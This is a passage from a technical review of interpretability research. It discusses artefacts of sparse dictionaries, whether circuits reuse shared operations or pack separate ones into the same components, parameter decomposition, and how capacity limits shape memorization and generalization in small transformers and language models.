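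Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a case in which a lookup latent is certainly an artefact. His network computes the absolute value of each input number exactly, as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and contains no stored examples. He trained a transcoder on data in which one particular input, with three nonzero numbers, made up 5% of the cases. The transcoder learned a latent for that input alone, because using one latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using the three that the general solution needs. Olah presents the result as preliminary. He could remove the artefact by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes in the input as the network does.

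Real models have similar narrow latents. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examines how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number larger than 11. Some of the latents that helped were active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. The sparsity penalty is a likely reason they are so narrow. Earlier work on the same model had suggested a somewhat different mechanism.

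### General latents with gaps

In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates in its place. For example, a latent for US cities may be active for every city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own latents.

The sparsity penalty encourages a latent for a specific feature to include a more general one. Suppose one feature means "starts with S" and another means "is the word 'short'", and that 10% of the S-words in the data are "short". With a separate latent of strength 1 for each feature, the average penalty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 per S-word. If the "short" latent's direction also includes the S feature, the S latent doesn't need to activate on "short", and the average penalty falls to 1. Shi and colleagues show that the reconstruction is equally exact in both cases, so reconstruction error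 can't distinguish them.

One example comes from the language model Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S agreed fairly well with a trained readout for that property, but it did not activate on "short". Switching off a latent for the word "short" lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by at most 0.5. Removing the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent eliminated the effect. This is good evidence of absorption, although it concerns a single latent on a spelling task.

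Absorption can hide a shared subroutine. A researcher who looked only at the S latent would think the model handles "short" by some other mechanism, even though later layers may receive the same "starts with S" signal for every word beginning with S.

### Dictionary size does not count features

Researchers choose the number of latents before training a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. The count grew more than tenfold while the model stayed the same, so none of these figures measures how many features the model has.

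Smaller dictionaries can also make separate features look like one. If French texts often mention Paris, a small dictionary may use a single latent for both French and Paris, although the model represents them separately. This effect, which researchers call hedging, can produce a latent that is active in different contexts even when the model uses no shared mechanism for them.

The latents in a larger dictionary aren't necessarily more basic. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a second dictionary was trained on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second dictionary had only 2,304 latents, with about four active for each direction, but it accounted for 55% of the variance in those directions. Many latents in the first dictionary may therefore have been combinations of simpler ones.

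Overlap between latent directions is equally uninformative. One Gemma-2-2B dictionary has 73,728 latents for a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap, whatever features the model contains.

### Partly random dictionaries score almost as well

That Gemma dictionary comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much a dictionary's scores depend on what it has learned. They fixed the directions of some dictionaries at random values and let the directions of others move only about 37 degrees from their random starting points. In a third kind, they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. They trained everything else as usual.

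| Test | Partly random dictionaries | Fully trained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| How well a description of a latent predicts its activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a single latent detects a named concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How precisely editing latents changes one fact | 0.73 | 0.72 |

So a plausible description of a latent is poor evidence that the model uses the corresponding feature. But these results don't show that trained dictionaries are useless. The partly random dictionaries still had many trained weights, and Shi and colleagues cite a test in which fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones on a known circuit. They also note that the editing test was informative at only one of the three sites where Korznikov and colleagues ran it.

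Korznikov and colleagues ran a more direct check on artificial data. They generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a particular problem for measuring superposition, since rare features are the ones a network can pack together with the least interference.

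### Which observations separate the two routes

| Observation | Does it separate packing from reuse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many rare latents, with more in a larger dictionary | No | Splitting a shared mechanism also produces them |
| Overlapping directions | No | Any dictionary with more latents than dimensions has them |
| One latent active in unlike contexts | Only weakly | The latent may merge several features |
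| The same swap has the same effect in unlike contexts | Yes, for the contexts tested | Later layers must respond to the latent in the same way in each |

The swap test is most convincing when the new answer matches a specific prediction, as when 1995 became 1998. Almost any large disturbance can make an answer wrong, but few would change only its last digit to the predicted value. A failed swap is weaker evidence because it can have more than one explanation. If changing one latent works in sums but not in citations, the model may have separate mechanisms, or another latent may have absorbed the citation case. Changing a group of related latents reduces the risk of mistaking absorption for separate mechanisms, though researchers usually choose the groups by hand.

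Even when swapping latents changes the answer as predicted, the model may store the mechanism more than once. When Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", latents for Texas were active as it computed the answer, Austin. Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with latents for California, and the model answered Sacramento. It therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, and it also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. But it could have one copy of the state capitals for this question and another for questions that name the state.

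Johnston and colleagues' networks seemed to learn two copies of a mechanism at different depths. A cross-layer transcoder is poorly suited to finding such copies because one of its latents can represent the same computation in several layers, so two copies could look like one. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which ordinary transcoders, one per layer, showed a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to latents in the first layer.

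Some checks avoid dictionaries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replicates one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies with the raw neurons of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and gets similar results. For feature splitting, decomposing the model's weights instead of its activations is a more direct check.

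## How each route shows up in circuits and weights

Shared subroutines may also show up in circuits. If switching off one attention head makes a network fail at two tasks, the tasks may share an operation. But the head may instead do two unrelated jobs, one for each task, and the circuits would look the same in either case.

Suppose that a head multiplies its input by a matrix made of two pieces:

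W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

The piece u₁v₁ᵀ measures how far the input points along v₁ and writes that amount of u₁ to the output. The other piece does the same with v₂ and u₂. If one task uses only u₁v₁ᵀ and another uses only u₂v₂ᵀ, the tasks have component overlap, which means they depend on the same component, regardless of what it does for each task. If both tasks use u₁v₁ᵀ, they also have functional reuse, because they depend on the same operation.

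Switching off the whole head breaks both tasks whether or not they share u₁v₁ᵀ. Removing only u₁v₁ᵀ breaks both tasks if they share it, and one task if they don't. The packed circuits described earlier would have much component overlap but no functional reuse, since many unrelated circuits use the same neurons.

### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) made an early comparison of whole circuits, using two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. In indirect-object identification, the model completes a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". In Colored Objects, the model reads a list of three objects of different colours and answers a question about the colour of one of them.

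To find the circuits, they ran the model on pairs of prompts with different answers and copied one head's output from one run into the other. They let the change reach only the model's output or certain later heads, and measured how much the answer changed. They started with the heads that directly affect the model's output and worked backwards from there.

In the sentence about Anna and Tom, early heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Inhibition heads turn this into a signal to ignore Tom. Mover heads, which promote whatever token they attend to, then attend to "Anna" instead. In Colored Objects, early heads detect that the question repeats the name of an object. A different set of heads passes on which object the question is about, and mover heads copy a colour. The two tasks shared 25 of 32 heads (78%) among the most important 2% for each task.

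The best evidence of functional reuse comes from an intervention by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-2 Medium. The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although its answer was always one of the three listed colours. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. The researchers forced these heads and a "negative mover" head to attend to the two wrong colours. A negative mover head makes whatever it attends to less likely. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

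Some improvement was to be expected, because the researchers' intervention specified which answers were wrong. The negative mover could suppress those answers directly, and changing it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. This second result is more informative because the inhibition heads work largely through the mover heads. As the circuit for names predicts, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. They evidently respond to an inhibition signal in the same way in both tasks. However, the model doesn't normally produce a useful inhibition signal for colour questions, so the intervention mainly shows what the shared heads can do.

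### Why shared components are weak evidence

Two tasks that both require copying a word from the prompt might well share an algorithm. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether unrelated tasks have separate circuits. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object identification, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

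For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part of the model affected the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of its examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. They used two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which approximate the effect of replacing each part without testing each one separately.

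They then measured how much accuracy a task lost when they switched off its own circuit, and subtracted the average loss from switching off the other five tasks' circuits. They call this difference the specificity gap. A gap near zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than the others do.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
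| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

When circuits are made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the same parts recur from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance about as much as removing the task's own. It seems unlikely that addition and science questions share a specific algorithm. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which is common for a head that contributes little.

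Simple counting explains some of the overlap. The smallest models, from the Gemma 2 family, each have 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, so an example's circuit contains about 23 parts. Under EAP-IG, more than 90% of the parts in these models' circuits were MLP blocks, and each model has only 26 of those. Any two sets of 20 or more blocks chosen from the same 26 must share most of their blocks, whatever the blocks do.

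The choice of method affects which parts appear in a circuit even more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts they share by the number of distinct parts across the two. The overlap was 0.56 between circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks, but only 0.23 between circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task. If each circuit had 50 parts, about 36 would be shared between tasks and 19 between methods. The 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium came from yet another method, applied only to attention heads, so it isn't strong evidence of a shared algorithm, though the change in the mover heads' behaviour still is.

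In the neuron results, different tasks use the same MLP blocks, but removing one task's neurons specifically harms that task. This could reflect packing, but a block has thousands of neurons, so two tasks could also use separate ones without superposition or reuse. The neurons in a task's circuit also make up only about 4% of those that matter for a typical example. The other 96% vary between examples, and this experiment can't show what they have in common. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect-object identification didn't reduce accuracy.

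Building circuits from dictionary latents instead of neurons didn't resolve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of latents were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Feature splitting could be one reason, since it makes a single operation seem to use different parts for different examples.

Experiments can show that two tasks rely on the same component without showing which step the tasks share. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight attention heads in the model Pythia-410M using prompts that varied only how often two symbols appeared. Switching off these heads also reduced accuracy on a task in ordinary English, which asked whether more reports supported one claim than another. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points when random heads from the same layers were switched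 off. The selected heads may weigh evidence in both tasks, but both asked for a yes or a no, so the heads may only help choose between those answers.

### What a shared head does in each task

A better check is to compare what a head responds to, and what its output does, in each task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, used prompts that gave three facts, each about whether an arrow between two named points was present. The instruction asked about either the first fact or the second. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they added a vector to the early activations to make the model answer about the other fact without changing the written instruction. This switched the answer on all 512 prompts in which the two facts differed.

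The same heads then responded to a different fact. In one late head of Gemma, the share of the response that came from the newly relevant fact rose by 97 percentage points. This is consistent with functional reuse, because a subroutine that fetches whichever fact the instruction specifies should respond to a different fact when its argument changes.

The head's effect on later heads is more relevant. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett fitted one linear map with the edit and one without it to predict how a later head responds to a change in an earlier one. If the later head responded the same way under both conditions, the average of the two maps would predict as well as the map for the matching condition. In Gemma, the matching map had a 53.6% lower error than the average, so the response depended heavily on the task. In Qwen, its error was only 5.0% lower. The measured response also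 includes everything that happens between the two heads, so a change in the map doesn't prove that either head performs a different operation.

Heads can behave much more consistently when the task stays the same and only the wording changes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. On average, 73% of the heads that represented the task in words were the same for both kinds of prompt, and they produced the same outputs. Similarly, *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the heads that matter most for translation are largely the same across language pairs, and that whether a given head helps or hinders the correct translation nearly always stays the same, whichever languages are involved.

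### Tests that separate reuse from packing

Researchers can use two other tests to distinguish a shared operation from separate operations in one component. They can move an intermediate value from one task into another, or change an operation and check every task that might use it. They also need to allow for a network that has learned the same operation twice, just as Johnston and colleagues' networks learned facts twice.

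| Test | Both tasks use one operation | One component holds two operations | Two components hold copies of one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off one component | Both tasks fail | Both tasks fail | Only one task fails |
| Move a value from task A into task B | B's answer changes to match the new value | No predictable change | B's answer changes to match if the copies use the same format |
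| Change one operation | Both tasks change in the same way | Only one task changes | Only one task changes |

Swapping addition latents between a plain sum and a journal citation is a successful test of the second kind in the table. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) gives another example. The experimenters removed the part of a model's activations that represented the interaction between two inputs, which lowered performance. When they inserted the corresponding part from a prompt that required the same task on a different subject, performance recovered. For a more complex interaction, whether this worked depended on the model and the subjects.

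Other transplants have failed even when simpler tests gave positive results. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined heads that a task needed and that often contained readable information about it. Restoring a head's original output within the same prompt repaired the damage from removing it. But moving the output to a different prompt did nothing, pushed the answer in the wrong direction or worked no better than a control. The same method worked in cases where the experimenters knew what result to expect. The failures don't prove that the model lacks a shared operation, because the relevant value could be spread over other components or depend on its context.

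A more demanding test is to change an operation and check whether everything that uses it changes too. Researchers could change the stored name of Carol's boss, then ask who Carol's boss is and who the boss of Bob's mother is, where Bob's mother is Carol. If the network stores the fact once, both answers should change. If it has a second copy in later layers for the second hop, editing the early copy should change only the direct answer. Johnston and colleagues distinguished these cases indirectly, using capacity curves. A clean edit, however, requires isolating one operation from everything else in the same weight matrix, and dividing the network into heads and MLP blocks doesn't do that.

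### Breaking weight matrices into operations

Parameter decomposition tries to isolate these operations by splitting the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each of the model's 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

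Each piece, called a rank-one subcomponent, reads from one direction and writes to another, like the two pieces of the head in the opening example. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate operations that act on features in superposition.

A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which few subcomponents matter for any given input. A separate network estimates the causal importance of each subcomponent at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1 and penalises any resulting change in the model's output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. Some of the multipliers are random, and an adversarial search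 picks others to change the output as much as possible.

Testing many combinations of subcomponents prevents the kind of splitting seen in dictionaries. Suppose a decomposition represented one operation with three identical subcomponents and marked a different one as important in each of three contexts. Each would give the right output if the other two were off. But the unimportant ones must also be harmless when they are on, and with all three on, the output would be three times too large. Without this requirement, a decomposition could reproduce the model's outputs perfectly by using a separate subcomponent for every training example, which would make it a lookup table with no relation to how the model works.

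The method had 38,912 subcomponents available but used only about 10,000, of which about 205 were important at an average token. Bushnaq and colleagues also ran it with half, twice and four times as many available. At all four sizes, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens. When they trained transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 latents on the same model, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. The subcomponent count therefore depends much less than the latent count on the size the researcher chooses, which makes it a better starting point for counting a model's mechanisms.

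The decomposition is still approximate. When the model ran with only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversarial search can also find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that ruin the output. KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of predictions and is zero when they match, was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160. If a model packs circuits together, the search should cause some failures, because it can add up small amounts of interference from many inactive circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know how much robustness a decomposition needs.

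Even a rank-one subcomponent can hold more than one operation. In some decompositions, a subcomponent seemed to contribute to one computation when its input pointed along v and to an unrelated one when the input pointed the opposite way. Bushnaq and colleagues penalized subcomponents that are important too often, to encourage the method to separate such pairs.

### Operations that span several heads

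An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a "query" from the current position with "keys" from earlier positions. In the model's second layer, every query and key subcomponent had weight in more than one head. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important on more than 96% of tokens, together directed attention to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had shown it strongly, not only in the single "previous-token head" to which researchers would normally attribute this behaviour. That head put about 60% of its attention on the token just before the current one.

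The same query subcomponent also interacted with a different key subcomponent that responded to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. This interaction directed attention to earlier boundaries, again across several heads, including the previous-token head. A single operation can therefore span many heads, each of which may also take part in other operations. This means two tasks may use different operations within the same head, or the same operation without having any important head in common.

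In a case study of brackets, a general mechanism helped with a specific task. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicted the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Subcomponents that attend to recent tokens helped carry information forward from the opening bracket, while others, some specific to angled brackets, determined what information moved. The model seems to use the same routing operation here as in ordinary text. Bushnaq and colleagues also found a circuit of only 14 subcomponents that predicted the bracket when most others were off. The circuit failed completely under adversarial combinations of the other subcomponents, so it left out computation the model depends on.

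In parameter decomposition, each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so if a model stored the same facts in an early and a late layer, the two copies should appear as separate subcomponents. This could make the method better than a cross-layer transcoder at detecting duplicate mechanisms, though it would first have to work on models large enough to store many facts.

Bushnaq and colleagues edited one operation by changing what a subcomponent wrote. The subcomponent was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and the edit made the model predict an "o" next, producing a surprised face. A conventional method, which trained a small correction to the same matrix on 947 examples, made the same change with fewer side effects, both near the emoticons and in other text. When trained on only ten examples, it had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere.

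The researchers picked this task because a few subcomponents seemed devoted to emoticons. It tests whether an edit can be precise, but not whether several tasks share an operation. To test sharing, they would need to change a subcomponent with several apparent uses, such as the query that works with both recent tokens and boundaries, and check that each use changed as predicted.

### Exceptions that depend on a rule

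A network can also combine a shared mechanism with stored answers in a single circuit. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition and on two-hop questions about invented people, and made 5% of the training answers wrong. No rule produces the wrong answers, so the networks could learn them only by memorizing.

The addition training set had 40,000 sums, about 2,000 of which had answers that were wrong in every digit. Recording which sums are wrong takes about 11,500 bits, and recording their answers takes about 24,600 more. As with the misprinted times table, the shortest description is a rule plus a list of exceptions, but that doesn't determine how a network will store the exceptions. It could recognise each exception and go straight to the stored answer, or it could work out the correct answer first and then change it.

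The networks learned the rule first. By step 4,000 of training, the addition network gave the correct answer to nearly all the sums with wrong labels, even though it had never seen those correct answers. It later memorized the wrong labels, and by the end of training it reproduced almost all of them while still answering new sums correctly.

Du and colleagues then looked for the correct answers inside the trained networks. For addition, they applied the model's final output step to activations from its third layer to predict the first digit of each sum. For sums with memorized wrong answers, this gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. After the fourth and last layer, the model gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorized one about 100%. In the two-hop network, a linear readout from a middle layer recovered the correct person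 more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The networks therefore still computed at least part of the correct answer before giving the wrong one.

Du and colleagues tested whether the two-hop network uses the readable value to produce a memorized answer, since the value could be an unused leftover. For a question such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", applying the rule requires identifying Adam's mentor, but looking up a memorized answer directly doesn't. They removed the directions from which a linear readout could identify this intermediate person. The memorized wrong answers became substantially less likely, though the effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions. The exceptions therefore depend partly on the same intermediate result as the rule.

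The circuits for correct and memorized answers also overlapped heavily, but the intervention is better evidence because it targeted a specific value. Still, the directions that represent the intermediate person could contain other information the memorized answers need. The milder effect suggests the network retrieves memorized answers from a combination of clues, including the original words of the question. Switching off important attention heads gave a similar result.

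After memorization, some neurons in the addition network kept nearly the same pattern of activity, with small changes for particular sums. One neuron was normally active when the total was between about 7,000 and 9,000. For 3,536 + 4,028, which equals 7,564 but was mislabeled as 6,108, its activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18 as the network memorized the exception. When Du and colleagues restored the MLP activations from before memorization, the network lost many of the memorized answers but still did well on new sums.

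Du and colleagues suggest that these networks reused the rule because training favours small changes to mechanisms that already exist. Lack of space probably isn't the reason. With four layers of width 256, the addition network should have roughly 3 million weights, while a list of all 40,000 training answers takes only about 520,000 bits. The networks were small, and the researchers kept the proportion of wrong answers low because a network given too many would eventually fail to learn the rule.

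Memorized passages in a pretrained language model may also combine shared and specific parts. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) studied Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125M could recite exactly, and found small circuits that could start or prevent a recitation. The circuits that prevented recitation also worked on computer code, emails and web pages, while the circuits that started it depended more on the type of text. This would fit a general mechanism for leaving a memorized passage and more specific ones for entering it, but the experiment didn't isolate the operation shared by the different types of text.

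## Which route limited capacity favours in language models

The small addition networks that kept a rule alongside a list of exceptions had plenty of room for both. Large language models have far less room relative to their training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text by their estimate. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 29 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), which is one bit for every 520 tokens.

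Text is repetitive, so it contains much less than 7 terabytes of information. But even if the text were compressed to a tenth of its size, it would still be nearly 200 times too large for the model. Superposition can't make the text fit, because it doesn't reduce the number of bits to store. The model has to drop most of the information, exploit regularities in the text so that there is less to store, or both.

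### What happens when a model fills up

Morris and colleagues studied this by training hundreds of transformers, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of different sizes. They needed to separate what a model remembers about particular training passages from what it knows about language in general, so they compared it with a reference model trained on much more text. If the reference needs 200 bits to specify a passage and the trained model needs only 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of that passage. For a passage x,

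memorized bits = max(0, log₂ p_model(x) − log₂ p_reference(x))

The researchers first trained networks on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. The networks memorized small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total amount they memorized reached a ceiling. A network with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision went unused.

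They then switched to passages of web text, also 64 tokens long, with duplicates removed. The models memorized the passages in small datasets, and their loss on new text rose as the dataset approached their storage capacity. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the loss on new text fell quickly. Researchers call this pattern double descent, and it is surprising because one would expect more data to help throughout.

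Memorization of individual passages fell at the same time. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With large training sets, they completed training passages about as often as unseen passages, so the remaining successes were due to predictable text.

A second test used a model's loss on a passage to predict whether the passage had been in its training data. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters trained on 19 million passages, the test scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With 171 million passages, it scored 0.55. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 300 bits per passage in the first case and 33 in the second.

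One theory, from Morris and colleagues, is that a full model has to share information between passages to save capacity, and that this sharing produces generalisation. The results fit this theory, since the improvement on new text began at larger datasets for larger models. But the measure of memorization counts only the passages on which the model beats the reference model. A small model that forgets details will do worse than a larger reference model on most passages, so its measured memorization of them will be zero even if it has learned no new rule. The fall in memorization is therefore weaker evidence than the lower loss on new text.

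That lower loss shows that the models learned something general, but not what they learned. A model could have replaced stored passages with features of the text, packed in superposition, or with mechanisms that each do one job for many passages. Either change would improve its predictions. Larger datasets also contain more examples of every pattern, so the models got better evidence about the patterns at the same time as they ran out of capacity.

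### Superposition before and after the switch

A similar switch occurs in a much smaller network whose contents are easy to inspect. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) used a limited number of examples to train the toy model that compresses a list of features and reconstructs it. The data had 10,000 features, each active in 0.1% of inputs, and the model usually had only two hidden dimensions. They scaled every input to length 1.

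With few training examples, the directions of the features looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was representing each example as a feature.

Two dimensions are enough for this because a ReLU can remove interference. Suppose that T examples have no active features in common and lie evenly around a circle of radius r. Reading an example along its own direction gives r², and reading it along a neighbour's direction gives r² cos(360°/T). A bias can subtract the second value, which leaves zero for every other example. The right example should read 1, so the radius must satisfy

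r² (1 − cos(360°/T)) = 1

This gives a radius of 1.2 for five examples, 6.8 for 30 and about 158 for 700. With unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorize any number of such examples, but it would need ever larger weights. In the trained networks, the vectors were longest at around 30 examples.

With about 5,000 examples or more, the network arranged features instead of examples. Five of the features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate numbers of examples, neither the examples nor the features had a clear arrangement, and the loss on new inputs peaked.

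The network used superposition first for examples and then for features. Features are more general, since a feature's direction works for every input that contains the feature. But each feature still has its own direction, and none can be derived from the others. So a network can go through double descent and stop memorizing examples without learning any rule that connects the things it stores.

The experiment also casts doubt on lack of room as the cause of the switch. Adam Jermyn, whose replication appears with the paper by Henighan and colleagues, compared two explanations. If the polygon fails because its weights become too large, stronger weight decay should make the switch happen earlier. If the network must be trained on each feature in several combinations to tell the features apart, the switch should depend on how often each feature has occurred.

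The frequency of the features affected when networks switched from memorizing examples to learning general features, but weight decay had no visible effect. Networks learned general features once each one had occurred about ten times in the training set. This relationship was less clean with more hidden dimensions, so frequency may not fully explain the switch. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, each ten times as common, and the switch came ten times earlier. Hobbhahn also found double descent in toy versions of an MLP layer and of a language model's final layer.

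Another of Jermyn's experiments shows that examples and features compete for the same space. One example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, and the network stored it in one of the five places in the pentagon, where a general feature would otherwise have been. Repetition can therefore lead a network to store a single example even after it has otherwise switched to general features.

### Whether small models learn rules more readily

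If limited capacity pushes networks towards rules, smaller networks should learn rules on tasks where larger ones memorize. *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) reports this result for single-digit addition and subtraction. Barron and White trained four transformers on 196 of the 200 possible problems, leaving out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5, and then tested each missing problem ten times. They also trained networks of the same four designs on the capitals of 50 places, and then on both tasks together.

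| Parameters (arithmetic version) | Missing problems solved, arithmetic only | Capitals recalled, capitals only | Missing problems solved, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |

Only the smallest network solved the missing problems, and it was also the only one that couldn't memorize the capitals. The results were similar when all the networks had the same weight decay and no dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). Training the largest network for 1.5 million steps didn't help.

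The smallest network probably had room to store every answer, which weakens this evidence for the effect of limited capacity. The answers to the arithmetic problems lie between 0 and 18 or between −9 and 9, so listing all 196 takes at most 196 × log₂ 19, or about 830 bits. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the lowest of the measured capacities, the smallest network could hold nearly 1,200 bits. The table may still have been hard to learn.

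The joint training is a more direct test, and it gave the opposite result. The second-smallest network now clearly lacked capacity. It recalled 88% of the capitals, down from 100%, and its arithmetic scores fell too, but it still solved none of the missing problems. The smallest network solved only 31% of the additions and 39% of the subtractions. The extra pressure lowered these networks' accuracy and did not lead them to learn a rule.

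The smallest network's success was also narrow. When Barron and White tested it on numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and 4.75% of the new subtractions. It had filled in four missing entries in a table without learning a general algorithm for addition. The original test had only four problems, and the reported scores came from each network's best point in training, chosen partly by its performance on those problems.

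*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tests the role of capacity more carefully. Song and Ye used division modulo a prime number p. The answer to a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b, ignoring multiples of p. For example, 3/5 is 2 modulo 7, because 5 × 2 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. They trained two-layer transformers with widths from 10 to 1,000 on half of all possible problems and tested them on the other half. The main experiments used ten primes from 97 to 139.

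Song and Ye found networks that were large enough to memorize the training answers but learned the rule without memorizing first. If capacity alone determined the route, a network would learn the rule immediately when it was too small to memorize the answers, and memorize first when it was large enough. For p = 107, the training answers contain about 38,000 bits. A network of width 62 has about 137,000 parameters and can hold about 107,000 bits, at their measured 0.785 bits per parameter. At least one of its ten training runs reached high accuracy on new problems no later than on the training problems.

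Their explanation is a race between two kinds of learning. They measured how long each network took to generalise on division, and how long it took to memorize random answers with the same information content. In epochs, or passes through the training data, the memorization time was roughly

T_mem ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1 f)

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the answers would take up. Filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 epochs by this formula, and filling half takes about 3,100. A small network is therefore slow to memorize long before it is full, which gives it time to find the rule.

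As networks get larger, they memorize faster, until they memorize before they generalize and grokking begins. Across the ten primes, the size at which the memorization and generalization times crossed almost perfectly predicted the order in which grokking appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.988, but it typically overestimated the size at which grokking began by about 48%. The fitted curves also predicted that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Some sizes still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199.

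Larger networks still learned the rule, however. In the fitted law, the time to generalise falls roughly as P^(−1.1), where P is the number of parameters, so doubling a network's size more than halves the time to learn the rule. The larger network memorises first but can still learn the rule sooner than the smaller one. Barron and White's larger networks never learned the rule. One likely reason for the difference is that Song and Ye used much stronger weight decay, which can keep a network changing after it has fitted its training data.

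Some rules need a large network. When Du and colleagues varied the size of their networks, wider ones were better at memorizing wrong answers. But a four-layer network of width 256, which was enough for addition, couldn't answer all new two-hop questions correctly, and it did worse as the share of wrong training answers increased. For that task, shrinking the network would have removed the rule along with the memorized wrong answers.

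### Facts and skills in released language models

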